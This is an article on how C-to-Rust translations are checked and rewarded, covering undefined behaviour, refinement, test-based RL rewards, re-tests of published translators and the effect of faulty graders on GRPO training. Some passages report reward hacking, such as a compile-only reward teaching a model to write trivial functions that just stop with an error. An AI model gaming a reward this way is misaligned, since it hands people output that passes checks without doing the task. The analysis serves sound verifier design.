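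Unspecified behaviour means that the standard allows several results and the compiler may pick any of them, without documenting its choice. Suppose each call to `next()` adds 1 to a counter that starts at 0 and returns the new value:

`printf("%d %d", next(), next());`

C does not say which argument the program evaluates first, so "1 2" and "2 1" are both right, but "7 7" is wrong.

With implementation-defined behaviour, the compiler also chooses, but its documentation must state the choice. Whether the type `char` can hold negative numbers is one such choice:

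`char c = 200; printf("%d", c);`

This normally prints −56 if `char` is signed and 200 if it is unsigned. On Linux, compilers usually make it signed for Intel processors and unsigned for ARM processors.

People sometimes mix up these categories. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists the order in which arguments are evaluated under undefined behaviour, which is accurate only in special cases such as `f(i++, i++)`, where two arguments change the same variable directly. A grader that treated the `printf` line as undefined would have no reason to reject "7 7".

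### Refinement and equality

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, use a definition of correctness from compiler research that allows for these choices. A translation refines its source if everything the translation can do is something the source program may do. Let $B_C(x)$ be the set of behaviours that the rules of C allow the source program on input $x$, and let $B_R(x)$ be the set of behaviours of the Rust program. The translation is right on $x$ if

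$$B_R(x) \subseteq B_C(x).$$

If $x$ triggers undefined behaviour, $B_C(x)$ contains every possible behaviour, so any translation is right on $x$. For the `printf` line, the set contains "1 2" and "2 1". Rust always evaluates arguments from left to right, so a direct translation can only print "1 2", but it is still right because that output is in the set.

A grader that runs the C program compares the translation's output with only one member of this set, the output of a binary built with one compiler and one set of options. If the compiler is correct, that output belongs to $B_C(x)$, so a translation that always matches it is right on $x$. But a translation can also be right when its output differs from the binary's. The GCC compiler often evaluates arguments from right to left on Intel processors, so its binary would print "2 1", and the grader would wrongly reject the Rust program that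 prints "1 2". If two builds of the C program print different outputs, no translation with a repeatable output can match both.

Okhravi and colleagues nevertheless choose equality for the TRACTOR benchmark. Their rule is that "C means what LLVM does" (LLVM is the compiler software on which Clang is built). A translation must reproduce the Clang binary's output even where it comes from undefined behaviour, as long as that output is consistent. This makes the verdict objective but ties it to one toolchain. They also show part of a translation with a comment that requires byte-for-byte identity with the C program built at `-O0`, which turns off optimisation.

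The benchmark's scoring tool skips every test marked as triggering undefined behaviour, so the rule should affect only the tests where nobody noticed it.

### Debug and release builds

The verdict can also depend on how the grader builds the Rust program. Signed overflow has defined behavior in Rust. By default, a debug build panics (stops with an error), while a release build wraps around. The table shows the results of comparing a direct translation of `grows` with a Clang binary for x = 2,147,483,647.

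| Rust build | Rust result | Compared with unoptimised C, which returns 0 | Compared with optimised C, which returns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | Panics | Rejected | Rejected |
| Release | Returns false | Accepted | Rejected |

All three rejections are false under refinement, because C allows any behaviour here.

C requires unsigned numbers to wrap around, so adding 1 to the largest unsigned number must give 0. A Rust translation that uses an ordinary `+` gives 0 in a release build but panics in a debug build, so it is correct only in the release build. Rust's `wrapping_add` wraps in both.

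The choice of build probably changes few verdicts on ordinary code. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) reran the programs behind 88 crashes and wrong integer results in published translations, using the other build. The result still differed from the C in 86 cases, and the two that no longer differed had been overflow panics.

### Reading outside an array

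If a C program tries to print the fourth element of a two-element array, it may print whatever is in memory there. Safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler guarantees memory safety, checks the index and panics, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) show with a two-element list in *Translating C To Rust*. A Rust programmer can handle the missing element differently, but cannot read the neighbouring memory in safe Rust.

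Unsafe Rust can attempt the same read through a raw pointer, but reading outside the array is undefined in Rust too, so nothing guarantees that the two programs print the same number. Schesch and Ernst (2026) note in *Agentic C to Rust translation* that the C program's behaviour may depend on the compiler, libraries, operating system and processor. Calling the original C code from Rust might reproduce that behaviour, but it would defeat the purpose of the translation.

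*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) states that direct conversion cannot both preserve the behaviour of a mature C codebase and guarantee Rust's safety. This is true if "behaviour" includes the effects of memory errors. On inputs that cause no such errors, the two aims are compatible, though the translator may have to reorganise the program.

### How compiler researchers handle it

Researchers who test compilers also have to keep undefined behaviour from causing false alarms. McKeeman's group checked for it only after finding a difference. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a generator of random C programs that avoids undefined behaviour from the start. Csmith analyses each program while generating it, for example to track where pointers may point and which variables an expression may change. It leaves out code whose result the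 C standard does not determine, so if a program behaves differently under two compilers for the same platform, at least one of them has a bug.

In three years, Csmith led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler the researchers tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. A C binary can therefore break the rules of C, and a translation that follows those rules will then fail an equality check against the binary. This is probably rare for ordinary code, which looks nothing like the random programs Csmith generates.

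A grader of translations can't generate its own C program, because the program to translate already exists. It can only choose the inputs and drop those that trigger undefined behaviour. Hassnain identifies these by running the C program with error-detecting tools and several compiler settings.

Translation validation proves that a particular translation refines its source. Kim and colleagues' tool R2C2 does this for translations from C to Rust. It compiles both programs to LLVM's intermediate language, a form between source code and machine code, so one set of rules covers both. An AI agent then writes a proof that the compiled Rust refines the compiled C, and the proof checker Rocq verifies it, so nobody has to trust the agent.

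In a test on Rust translations of 519 small C programs, which averaged 13 lines, R2C2 proved 486 translations correct, gave a counterexample for 26 and failed on 7. Only three of the counterexamples were real errors. In one of these, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit `int`. A string of $2^{32} + 3$ characters therefore gets the length 3, and the C program processes only three characters, while the Rust version panics. The C program's behaviour is surely a mistake, but a faithful translation would have to reproduce it.

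The other 23 counterexamples arose because R2C2 starts from compiled code, in which Clang has already replaced some undefined behaviour with a definite result. One program creates a table with `sum + 1` columns. If `sum` is the largest `int`, the addition overflows, and C allows any behaviour. The compiled C wraps around and reserves $2^{31}$ columns, while the Rust panics. The C source allows the panic, but the compiled code does not, so R2C2 reported an error. A check based on refinement can therefore reject correct translations if its specification includes the compiler's choices.

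Requiring equal outputs also causes false alarms. Kim and colleagues ran an older tool, VERT, on the same translations, and it reported counterexamples for 120 that R2C2 had proved correct. In 32 cases, the cause was VERT's requirement that outputs be equal, which fails, for instance, when the C has undefined behaviour and the Rust panics. Another 65 came from inputs that an input contract would exclude, such as an array of the wrong length.

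On average, R2C2 took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 per translation. That is affordable for auditing a sample of programs but too slow to use as a training reward.

### When refinement allows too much

Refinement avoids rejecting correct translations, but it can accept useless ones. Wallach's slides contain a small password checker in C. It copies the user's input into an 8-byte buffer, compares it with "s3cr8tpw" and prints "Welcome!" if they match. A longer input can overflow the buffer and overwrite the variable that records success, so the program may also print "Welcome!" for a wrong password. Google's Gemini translated the program into safe Rust that simply compares the two strings.

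Requiring equality with the C binary would count Gemini's version as wrong on some long passwords, because Gemini's version doesn't let the intruder in. Refinement accepts it, since overflowing the buffer is undefined behaviour. But even the correct password overflows the buffer, because it has 8 characters and C stores a zero byte after the last one, so it needs 9 bytes. By the rules of C, the program may do anything when it receives the correct password, so a Rust program that never prints anything is a valid refinement.

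If a grader drops every input that triggers undefined behaviour, it drops the correct password along with every other input of 8 or more characters. The remaining inputs are short, wrong passwords, for which the program should output nothing, so an empty Rust program would earn the full reward. Before using such a filter, a developer should check that the remaining inputs still exercise the program's main purpose. Here they don't, and the remedy is to enlarge the buffer in the C program before using it as a reference.

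### Whether a translation should keep the bugs

Refinement settles part of the dispute over bugs in the source. If a bug causes undefined behaviour, a translation may stop with an error instead of reproducing what the source does. Bugs with a defined result, such as always cutting long names short, are harder because refinement requires the translation to reproduce them, but the program's owner may want them fixed.

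Schesch and Ernst favor preserving the original behavior in ACTOR, a translation system built on coding agents. Its prompt for libraries includes the instruction "Do NOT fix bugs in the original C code". A translated library has to work as a drop-in replacement, and other programs may rely on the original's quirks. C's `sscanf` reads the number 30 from "30s" because it only needs the text to begin with a number. A Rust version that rejects "30s" as malformed is arguably better, but it would stop working for anyone with "30s" in a settings file.

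Source code often doesn't show which of a program's oddities matter. In one of ACTOR's failures, the C program prints its entire input when the search pattern is empty, while the Rust version reads another pattern. Schesch and Ernst call the Rust behaviour arguably better, but note that the C programmer never said whether the original behaviour was essential or accidental. Okhravi and colleagues consider it most dangerous to change a program's behaviour without involving its developers, and think it is better to preserve even undefined behaviour than to change it silently.

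Preservation also gives a clear training signal. A translation of SPHINCS+, a digital signature program in the TRACTOR benchmark, must produce exactly the same bits as the C program. ACTOR translated 36 of the 128 SPHINCS+ configurations correctly without comparing its work with the C program, and all 128 after adding a comparison step. This is strong evidence for exact checks where the task needs exact outputs. It is weaker evidence about bugs, because any deviation from the correct signature would be an error anyway.

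The case for repair is that removing C's memory-safety vulnerabilities is the reason for migrating, so a translation that reproduced them would have little point. DARPA's *TRACTOR* page describes the goal as Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write, without those vulnerabilities. Wallach attributes roughly 70% of reported flaws in critical systems to them.

The strongest evidence comes from *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026), which translated 115 working eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. It found nine bugs in the C versions, and the developers have fixed eight. One program, `bashreadline`, sends an 84-byte record of each command a user types, but it never clears the record first. After a short command such as `ls`, the rest of the record holds leftover data, including addresses that help an attacker locate the kernel in memory. When language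 models translated two similar programs, their translations reproduced the leaks in the C versions.

Some of the nine bugs don't involve undefined behaviour. The program `biostacks` uses the size of a pointer instead of the size of the text it points to, so it shortens 16-byte command names to 8 bytes. Katran, a program that Meta uses to distribute network traffic, has `=` where the programmer meant `==`, so it changes a value in its statistics instead of comparing it. A translation that fixed either bug would fail both the equality and refinement tests.

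The eight fixes show that developers wanted these bugs gone once somebody had pointed them out, but not that they want a translator to make such changes without telling them. Both sides could still accept a translation that keeps the defined behaviour and comes with a list of suspected bugs.

Of the 30 causes of failure that Schesch and Ernst list in ACTOR's results, 11 involve Rust behaviour that they consider arguably better than the C. In two of these, the C program splits a long line and tries to run the second half as a command. The benchmark marked the Rust versions wrong because it required identical output.

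Translations done by hand don't settle what equivalence means either. Li, Wang and colleagues asked students to translate real C programs into safe Rust, and nearly all of the 33 translations they analysed differed from the C in some way. Some differences were mistakes, but others arose because the students handled undefined behaviour differently. In the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, Sanjit Seshia, who works on one of the TRACTOR teams, says that a translation must preserve the program's "core functionality" and also satisfy security properties. A grader can apply that standard only after somebody has said which functionality is core.

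### What a reward needs for each aim

A reward can serve either aim if its designers decide in advance how to treat each kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour of the C program | To preserve | To repair |
|---|---|---|
| Defined and wanted | Match the C | Match the C |
| Defined but faulty | Match the C | Match a corrected version of the C |
| Unspecified | Accept every result that C allows | Accept every result that C allows |
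| Undefined | Leave the input out | Test for a stated response, such as an error message |

A definition of preservation has to name a platform, because implementation-defined choices such as whether `char` is signed depend on it. It also has to fix one Rust build or require two builds to pass. The hardest part is finding the inputs with undefined behaviour, since no tool detects all of them. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li et al., 2025) requires agreement only on inputs that cause no memory errors in the C, which removes the conflict with safe Rust. But signed overflow is usually not a memory error, so a grader that follows this definition may still reject a translation for panicking on `grows`.

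Repair needs a source of right answers other than the original program. Dasu and colleagues limit their equivalence proofs to safe conditions. If $\Phi(x)$ means that all calls to the kernel succeed and that uninitialised memory contains zeros, they require

$$\Phi(x) \Rightarrow \text{the C and Rust programs have the same effects on } x.$$

A Rust version of `bashreadline` that clears its record satisfies this, because the C version's unused bytes are also zero under the condition. The condition doesn't help with `biostacks`, which shortens names even when every call succeeds. Dasu and colleagues say that when the C has a bug like this, the only way to establish equivalence is to correct the C and then compare the Rust with the corrected version.

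The model also needs to be given the repairs that the grader requires. The prompt could say, for example, that the program must reject a password longer than 8 characters with an error message. Schesch and Ernst looked at 26 projects in another benchmark, CRUST-Bench, that ACTOR passed only when given the tests. In 21 of them, the tests required something that could not be worked out from the C code, such as output without the final line break that the C program prints. A reward based on such tests would penalise faithful translations.

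Some divergences will come from bugs in the source program that the grader doesn't know about. In Dasu and colleagues' system, a language model decides whether a divergence is a bug in the C or an error in the translation. If it reports a bug in the C, the system stops so that a developer can review the claim. In training, rewarding every divergence that the judge classifies as a bug in the C would teach the model being trained to produce errors that look like repairs. It is safer to hold these cases for a person, who can correct the C or keep the rejection, as with a program that appears to beat the reference.

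## How well C-to-Rust checks work

If matching the C program is the goal of a translation, the C program can also supply the expected outputs for a training reward. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, do this in TRAVEL, a system that trains language models to translate single C functions:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, writes five test inputs for a C function.
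2. TRAVEL runs the C function on these inputs and stores the outputs.
3. The model in training writes eight translations. TRAVEL compiles each one and runs it on the same five inputs.
4. A translation scores −1 if it doesn't compile or matches none of the stored outputs. Otherwise it scores the share of outputs that it matches, so four out of five earns 0.8.

Suppose a translation is wrong on 10% of inputs. If the five inputs are a random sample, the translation passes all of them with probability

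$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

and then earns as much as a correct one. It would take 29 random inputs to bring this probability below 5%, or 299 if the translation is wrong on only 1% of inputs.

A model chooses TRAVEL's inputs rather than drawing them at random, and it may aim for difficult cases. Luo and colleagues accept that five inputs can miss corner cases, but cite earlier work in which five tests from a smaller model executed 87.2% of a program's lines. However, a test can execute a faulty line without exposing the fault. The inputs can also cause false rejections, because a correct translation may score only 0.8 if one input triggers undefined behaviour.

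Test results make up half of TRAVEL's reward. The other half comes from a second model that scores the translation and the reasoning behind it. This model learned to score from an earlier search, in which translations earned +1 for passing all five tests and −1 otherwise. A gap in the tests therefore affects both halves of the reward.

With the full reward, a 7-billion-parameter model translated 71.1% of 515 test functions correctly, compared with 68.3% before reinforcement learning. It translated 70.1% correctly without the test half of the reward and 70.3% without the learned half. Both results are only four or five functions below the full reward's, so they are weak evidence about which half matters more.

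### Other rewards for translation

Luo and colleagues had no tests for another 207 functions, from the Linux kernel and Huawei's products, so they reported how many of the translations compiled, which is weak evidence of correctness. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, trained one version of their model with a reward only for compiling. That version's translations compiled 97.9% of the time, but none was correct. The model had learned to write trivial functions, such as ones that simply stop with an error.

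Their standard reward adds the share of tests passed to a compilation score of $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the number of compiler errors. A function that compiles but fails every test scores 1, while a translation that is right except for one compiler error scores 0.5, because it can't run and so passes no tests. Even so, this reward gave the best result, with 43.5% of translations correct, compared with 39.8% for a reward based on tests alone, a difference of about five functions out of 145.

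Feng and colleagues could not run tests for 310 of the 2,680 training examples, so they rewarded similarity to an existing Rust version, as measured by CodeBLEU. CodeBLEU compares the text and structure of two programs, so a translation with one wrong operator can score almost as well as a correct one.

A reward can also give different amounts of credit for passing only some of the tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiReasonTrans*, pay 0.6 for passing six tests out of ten and add a separate reward for short answers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodePivot*, compared four rules while training a model to translate Python into nine other languages. If $x$ is the share of tests passed, their preferred rule pays

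$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1-\lambda^{-x}}{1-\lambda^{-1}}, \qquad \lambda > 1,$$

which is more than $x$ for any partly correct program. With $\lambda = 10$, for example, a program earns 0.76 for passing half the tests and 0.94 for passing four-fifths. The table shows the share of programs that each version of the model translated correctly.

| Reward | Python to Rust (100 tasks) | All nine languages (900 tasks) |
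|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 40.3% | 52.0% |
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | 51.0% | 60.6% |
| Less than $x$ for partial success | 47.7% | 60.9% |
| Exactly $x$ | 53.7% | 61.3% |
| More than $x$ for partial success | 49.7% | 64.7% |

Generous partial credit worked best overall of the four scoring rules but came third for Rust. With 100 Rust tasks, differences of a few points could be chance. One drawback of this rule is that passing the last fifth of the tests adds only 0.06 to the score, which makes little difference when other attempts in the group score 0. Those tests often cover the corner cases in which a translation behaves differently from its source.

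In *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision*, Yuki, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict whether a translation would pass its tests. They use these predictions instead of running tests during reinforcement learning, so they don't have to run compilers and interpreters for 25 languages at every step. They train the reward model on translations that passed every test and ones that failed many, and discard everything in between, so its training data lacks the nearly correct translations that are hardest to judge. The reward model still provided a useful signal, and their smaller model improved by 13% on average, as measured by executing its translations.

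### Re-testing eleven translators

All these rewards rest on the assumption that passing the check is good evidence of a correct translation. Hassnain tested that assumption on published translators, which use similar checks to repair their output and to measure success rates. The survey covers 34 systems that translate C to Rust with a language model. In 25 of them, the model revises its translation based on how it behaves on test inputs, but only six of those 25 have reported results on inputs not already used for repairs. Only one of the 34 systems had its check tested on translations known to be wrong.

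Hassnain could run both the original C and the translated Rust released for eleven systems. Scripts generated new inputs, ran both programs on them and compared every observable output, including return values, printed text, exit codes and files.

To exclude undefined behaviour, Hassnain counted a divergence only if the C program met three conditions on that input:

- It ran without a warning from two sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors and undefined operations, under both GCC and Clang.
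- It gave the same result at three optimisation levels. A program that reads a variable it never set may pass the sanitizers but change its answer when the compiler arranges memory differently.
- It gave the same result with `char` signed and unsigned.

These conditions don't catch everything. Hassnain had to exclude two divergences by hand, one of them in a program that read leftover memory without triggering the sanitizers.

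Many inputs can expose the same mistake, so Hassnain grouped the divergences by cause and called each cause a defect. All eleven systems had released defective translations. Of the 160 defects, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. The defects affected 126 translations, about 13% of the nearly 1,000 tested.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126. For 81 of these, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. In three of the other five cases, the check ran such an input but compared only part of the output.

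| System | Its own check | Defective translations | Defective but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Random inputs and a model checker | 48 of 305 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | Random inputs | 6 of 286 | 0 |
| C2SaferRust | Test scripts for command-line tools | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| RustMap | Test files and output logs | 14 of 94 | 1 |
| His2Trans | Library tests | 2 of 8 | 2 |
| SACTOR | Tests of whole programs | 5 of 34 | 5 |
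| ACTOR | Hidden benchmark tests | 36 of 149 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | Example tests, then random inputs | 9 of 100 | 1 |

The other three systems each had one defective translation and no recorded verdict for it.

FLOURINE's check correctly rejected all six of its defective files. For 20 of the 286 files, its developers mistakenly released a rejected first attempt instead of the translation that passed.

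### Checks that compared too little

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) was meant to check translations more thoroughly than testing does. It first compiles the source program to WebAssembly, a low-level format, and mechanically converts the result into Rust. This Rust copy is almost unreadable but should behave like the original. A language model then writes a readable translation, and a test program calls both Rust versions and asserts that their outputs are equal. The test program can run on random inputs or under Kani, a model checker that covers all possible inputs up to a limit on loop repetitions. With VERT, 42% of translations passed Kani's check.

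In the released code, Kani never reached the assertion in any of the 90 recorded passes. The test program ran the translation with the fixed value 12, then let the Rust copy take 0 or 1 as its input, and never reached the comparison of their results. Kani reported success because an assertion that never runs can't fail. The command for random testing only replayed saved inputs, and only 2 of the 506 benchmark programs came with any.

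One translation that passed both checks should compute hexagonal numbers, $n(2n-1)$. The Rust version adds up the first $n$ odd numbers, which gives $n^2$. For $n = 3$ the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. The two formulas agree only when

$$n(2n-1) = n^2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n = 0 \text{ or } n = 1.$$

So Kani would have missed this error even if it had reached the assertion, because it allowed only the values 0 and 1. A test with $n = 1$ would also miss the error despite executing every line of both functions, so full line coverage does not rule out such errors.

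Hassnain also ran proper random testing for 30 seconds on each of 36 defective VERT functions. The testing reported a failure for 24 of them, but only 6 of these were real divergences on inputs where the C is well defined. The other 18 functions were also defective, but the failures reported for them didn't show it. A check like this would also reject correct translations.

SACTOR accepted a wrong translation of a poker program because it checked only the exit code. In the translation, a helper function returns true for every card. The program's own test printed a failure message but ended with exit code 0, which normally means success.

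RustMap translated the compression program bzip2. Its check compressed a file with the Rust version, decompressed the result with the C version and compared the output with the original file. This is a reasonable way to test a compressor, because two correct compressors can produce different files. But before decompressing, the check ran the compressed file through `bzip2recover`, a tool that salvages data from damaged archives. Every file the Rust version produced began with 5,000 zero bytes, and the ordinary decompressor rejects such files. The recovery tool removed those bytes, so the check missed the fault.

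A test of C2SaferRust's version of `head`, which prints the start of a file, sent the output to a device that always reports a full disk. The test checked only the error message and exit code, so it did not detect that the program was losing 4,095 bytes of the file.

### Inputs nobody tried

ACTOR's comparison worked well on the inputs it had. When Hassnain reran 1,129 of them, they exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. The 26 defective translations it accepted failed on other inputs. Fourteen of these failed only because of how they read numbers. When reading a whole number, C's `scanf` accepts " 12" and reads 3 from "3.14", while Rust's usual parsing function rejects both. Nine others crashed on missing values or invalid Unicode.

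The standard functions in C and Rust read numbers differently, so a model can make the same translation mistake in many programs. Adding a few oddly formatted numbers to every test suite would catch many of these mistakes.

Running many more inputs doesn't help if they all fall outside the range where the translation fails. Another system, Syzygy, produced a translation of a compressor that reportedly passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. But the translation fails on an empty file, for which the C version writes a short valid archive and the Rust version writes nothing.

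*AdaTrans* (2026) describes a system that translates single C files to Rust and chooses its repairs according to the kind of error it finds. Its repair loop compares each translation with expected outputs stored for the problem. For 7 of the 100 problems whose translations compiled, the C program itself did not reproduce the stored outputs, so a translation could pass the tests only by behaving differently from the C program. Three of the system's nine defective translations had followed the stored outputs rather than the C program. Running the C program on the stored tests before translation would reveal the conflict.

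### How far to trust the re-test

The re-test also depends on its inputs. To measure how much it could miss, Hassnain planted small bugs in translations that agreed with the C, for example by changing `<` to `<=` or adding 1 to a constant, and counted how many the new tests caught. The tests caught from 20% of the bugs for C2SaferRust to 91% for PtrTrans, one of the three systems without a recorded verdict. Most of the missed C2SaferRust bugs were in code that the test inputs never executed. A translation with no reported defect may therefore still be wrong, especially for the systems with low detection rates.

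The count of 160 defects could be too high because it includes 12 cases where the Rust follows a bug fix or a stored output instead of the C, and some owners would prefer the Rust behavior. Hassnain also added three exclusion rules after seeing the cases they cover, which could bias the result. But these rules removed only 3 of the 180 candidate defects, so the count would have been slightly higher without them.

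A language model grouped the divergences into defects and decided which ones to exclude. A researcher who had not seen its labels checked a sample of 12 cases. The researcher and the model agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but differed on whether to count two of the 12 cases, so the total of 160 is approximate. The systems studied may not be typical, since they include only those whose developers released working code. These limitations don't affect the clearest cases, such as the assertion that never ran.

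### Searching for divergences

If most errors escape because nobody tries the right input, one remedy is to search for inputs on which the two programs differ. Li and colleagues built ACToR (unrelated to ACTOR) to do this. They define equivalence only over inputs that cause no memory errors in the C. One agent translates the program. A second agent reads the C and the Rust, writes a program that generates test inputs, and looks for inputs on which the outputs differ. Each round adds three of these as tests, and the first agent has to repair the translation without failing the earlier tests. ACToR starts with 15 tests and has 45 after ten rounds.

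With a search for errors, translations of six small command-line programs passed 98.2% of hidden tests, up from 89.2%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 94.7% without the search. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, but the comparison suggests that searching for errors can help more than switching to a better model.

Li and colleagues also compared this search with one that added tests to execute more lines of the C code. On 57 Unix utilities, ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the tests from the coverage search, while the coverage search's translations passed only 58.4% of ACToR's tests. These figures exaggerate the difference in quality. ACToR keeps a test only if one of its own earlier translations failed it, and the same model wrote the coverage search's translations, so they probably shared many of the mistakes those tests catch.

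A fairer comparison ran both sets of translations on tests that had not been used to produce either. ACToR's translations did better than Claude Opus 4.6's on 32 of the 57 utilities, worse on 3 and equally well on 22.

The search took about two and a half hours and $29 per utility, which is too slow and expensive to run for every verdict in training. A developer could run it once on each C program and store the inputs it finds for use in the reward. But these inputs target the mistakes in one set of translations, and a model in training may make different mistakes.

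An aggressive search also needs a good rule for which inputs are valid tests. ACToR requires the C program to run successfully on each new test, but a program can do that despite undefined behaviour. Adding Hassnain's three conditions would filter out most inputs that trigger undefined behaviour. ACToR also handles only single-threaded command-line programs that give the same output on every run.

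Once a translator has used a test for repairs, passing that test is weak evidence that the translation is right in general. Li and colleagues therefore measured success on separate tests. Separate tests are necessary, but they miss the same errors as the repair tests if they also lack unusual inputs. ACTOR and AdaTrans both evaluated their translations on inputs that their repair loops had not used, and both still accepted defective translations.

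### Planting bugs to test the check

Heimdall, the translator of eBPF programs, was the only system in the survey whose developers had tested its check. Dasu and colleagues first compared programs with themselves, and the check correctly found no difference in any of the 359 cases. They then changed a single field in a compiled program and ran it to confirm that its behaviour had changed. The check caught all 119 of these altered programs.

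Neither result means much alone, because a check that always reports "equivalent" would pass the first test and one that always reports "different" would pass the second. Even with both results, the check could miss up to 2.5% of errors, at 95% confidence, if the 119 changes were a random sample of possible errors. Real translation errors may also be subtler than a change to one field.

Planting bugs would have revealed the fault in VERT almost immediately, since a check that never compares two outputs accepts nearly every altered program. It would also have exposed SACTOR's reliance on the exit code if the planted bug had made that test print its failure message. The method suits training rewards because a developer needs to do it only once, before training starts. The bugs should go into otherwise correct translations and include mistakes that models are known to make, such as parsing numbers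 too strictly.

Dasu and colleagues also planted bugs in C programs to test whether Heimdall would report them. It found 13 of 16 and raised no false alarms on 18 correct programs. In one of the three it missed, the C program sends out 32 bytes when only the first 16 are meant to be public. The language model copied this leak into the Rust, so the two programs were equivalent and the check found no difference.

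### Symbolic checks

Heimdall compares the two compiled programs without test inputs. It follows every path through them with symbols in place of concrete values, which produces a formula for each program's results. A solver then looks for an input on which the formulas differ. For VERT's hexagonal numbers, $n = 2$ would be such an input, because $n(2n-1)$ and $n^2$ differ there. If no such input exists, the programs are equivalent under the safe conditions that the check assumes.

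Dasu and colleagues proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent in this way. They proved parts of three more, and the last three were too complex to finish. eBPF programs are unusually well suited to the method because the Linux kernel accepts only small programs whose loops are certain to end. In ordinary C programs the number of paths can grow without limit, so a symbolic check usually has to cap the number of loop repetitions. A check that stops at ten repetitions would miss an error that first appears on the hundredth.

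A symbolic check can still help in training if it runs on a sample of the translations the reward has accepted. For each error it finds, the check provides an input that exposes the error. A developer can add that input to the reward's tests after confirming that the C program's behaviour on it is defined.

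## What wrong verdicts do to a model in training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares the rewards for a model's attempts at the same problem. It gives program $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

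### One group of eight programs

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task whose reference has a bug. Six programs are correct and two share the bug. If the tests expose it, the grader pays 1 to each of the two faulty programs and 0 to each of the six correct ones. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58.$$

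With a correct reference, the faulty programs would get an advantage of −1.73 and the correct ones +0.58. The bug in the reference reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size.

The table shows how the advantages change as the bug becomes more common.

| Programs with the bug | Advantage of each faulty program | Advantage of each correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
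| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

A rare bug gets the largest advantage, and on this problem the pressure towards it ends only when all eight programs have it. If no program has the bug, the grader rejects all eight. Every reward then equals the mean, every advantage is 0 and the problem teaches nothing. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

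A wrong reference damages training on problems where the model sometimes makes the same mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong answer in an answer key "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. Mistakes in references written by a related model are more likely to be active.

Partial credit doesn't necessarily help. If the reward is the share of tests passed and one expected output in 100 is wrong, the six correct programs earn 0.99 and the two faulty ones earn 1. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference, so the advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantages would be only −0.0025 and +0.0075.

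### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Random errors do much less harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on MBPP's short Python tasks. Each time training reached a problem, they reversed all the test results for the group with probability $p$. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage, as the faulty reference did above, so the average advantage is

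$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

With $p = 0.2$, a correct program that should get +0.58 gets +0.35 on average, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. The average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the error-free result up to $p = 0.2$, was about 2 points lower at $p = 0.3$, and dropped substantially at $p = 0.4$. These estimates are imprecise. At $p = 0.2$, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

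The way errors fall within a group also matters. At the same 10% rate, the model's final score was 86.3% when the results of individual programs were reversed and 88.3% when whole groups were reversed. The 86.3% figure comes from only two runs.

A faulty reference reverses the group's verdicts every time training reaches the problem, so $p$ is 1 and the average advantage is $-A$. Each repetition makes the mistake more likely. Plesner and colleagues say their planted errors don't model this kind of blind spot.

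*Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a grader by $J$, the share of correct programs it accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. If $J$ is positive, errors mostly slow learning. If it is zero or negative, more training brings no improvement or makes the model worse. In the group of eight, $J$ is $0 - 1 = -1$. Averaging $J$ over a dataset can hide such failures. If the grader is perfect on 90% of problems and has a $J$ of −1 on the rest, the average is 0.8, even though a tenth of the problems train the model to write wrong programs.

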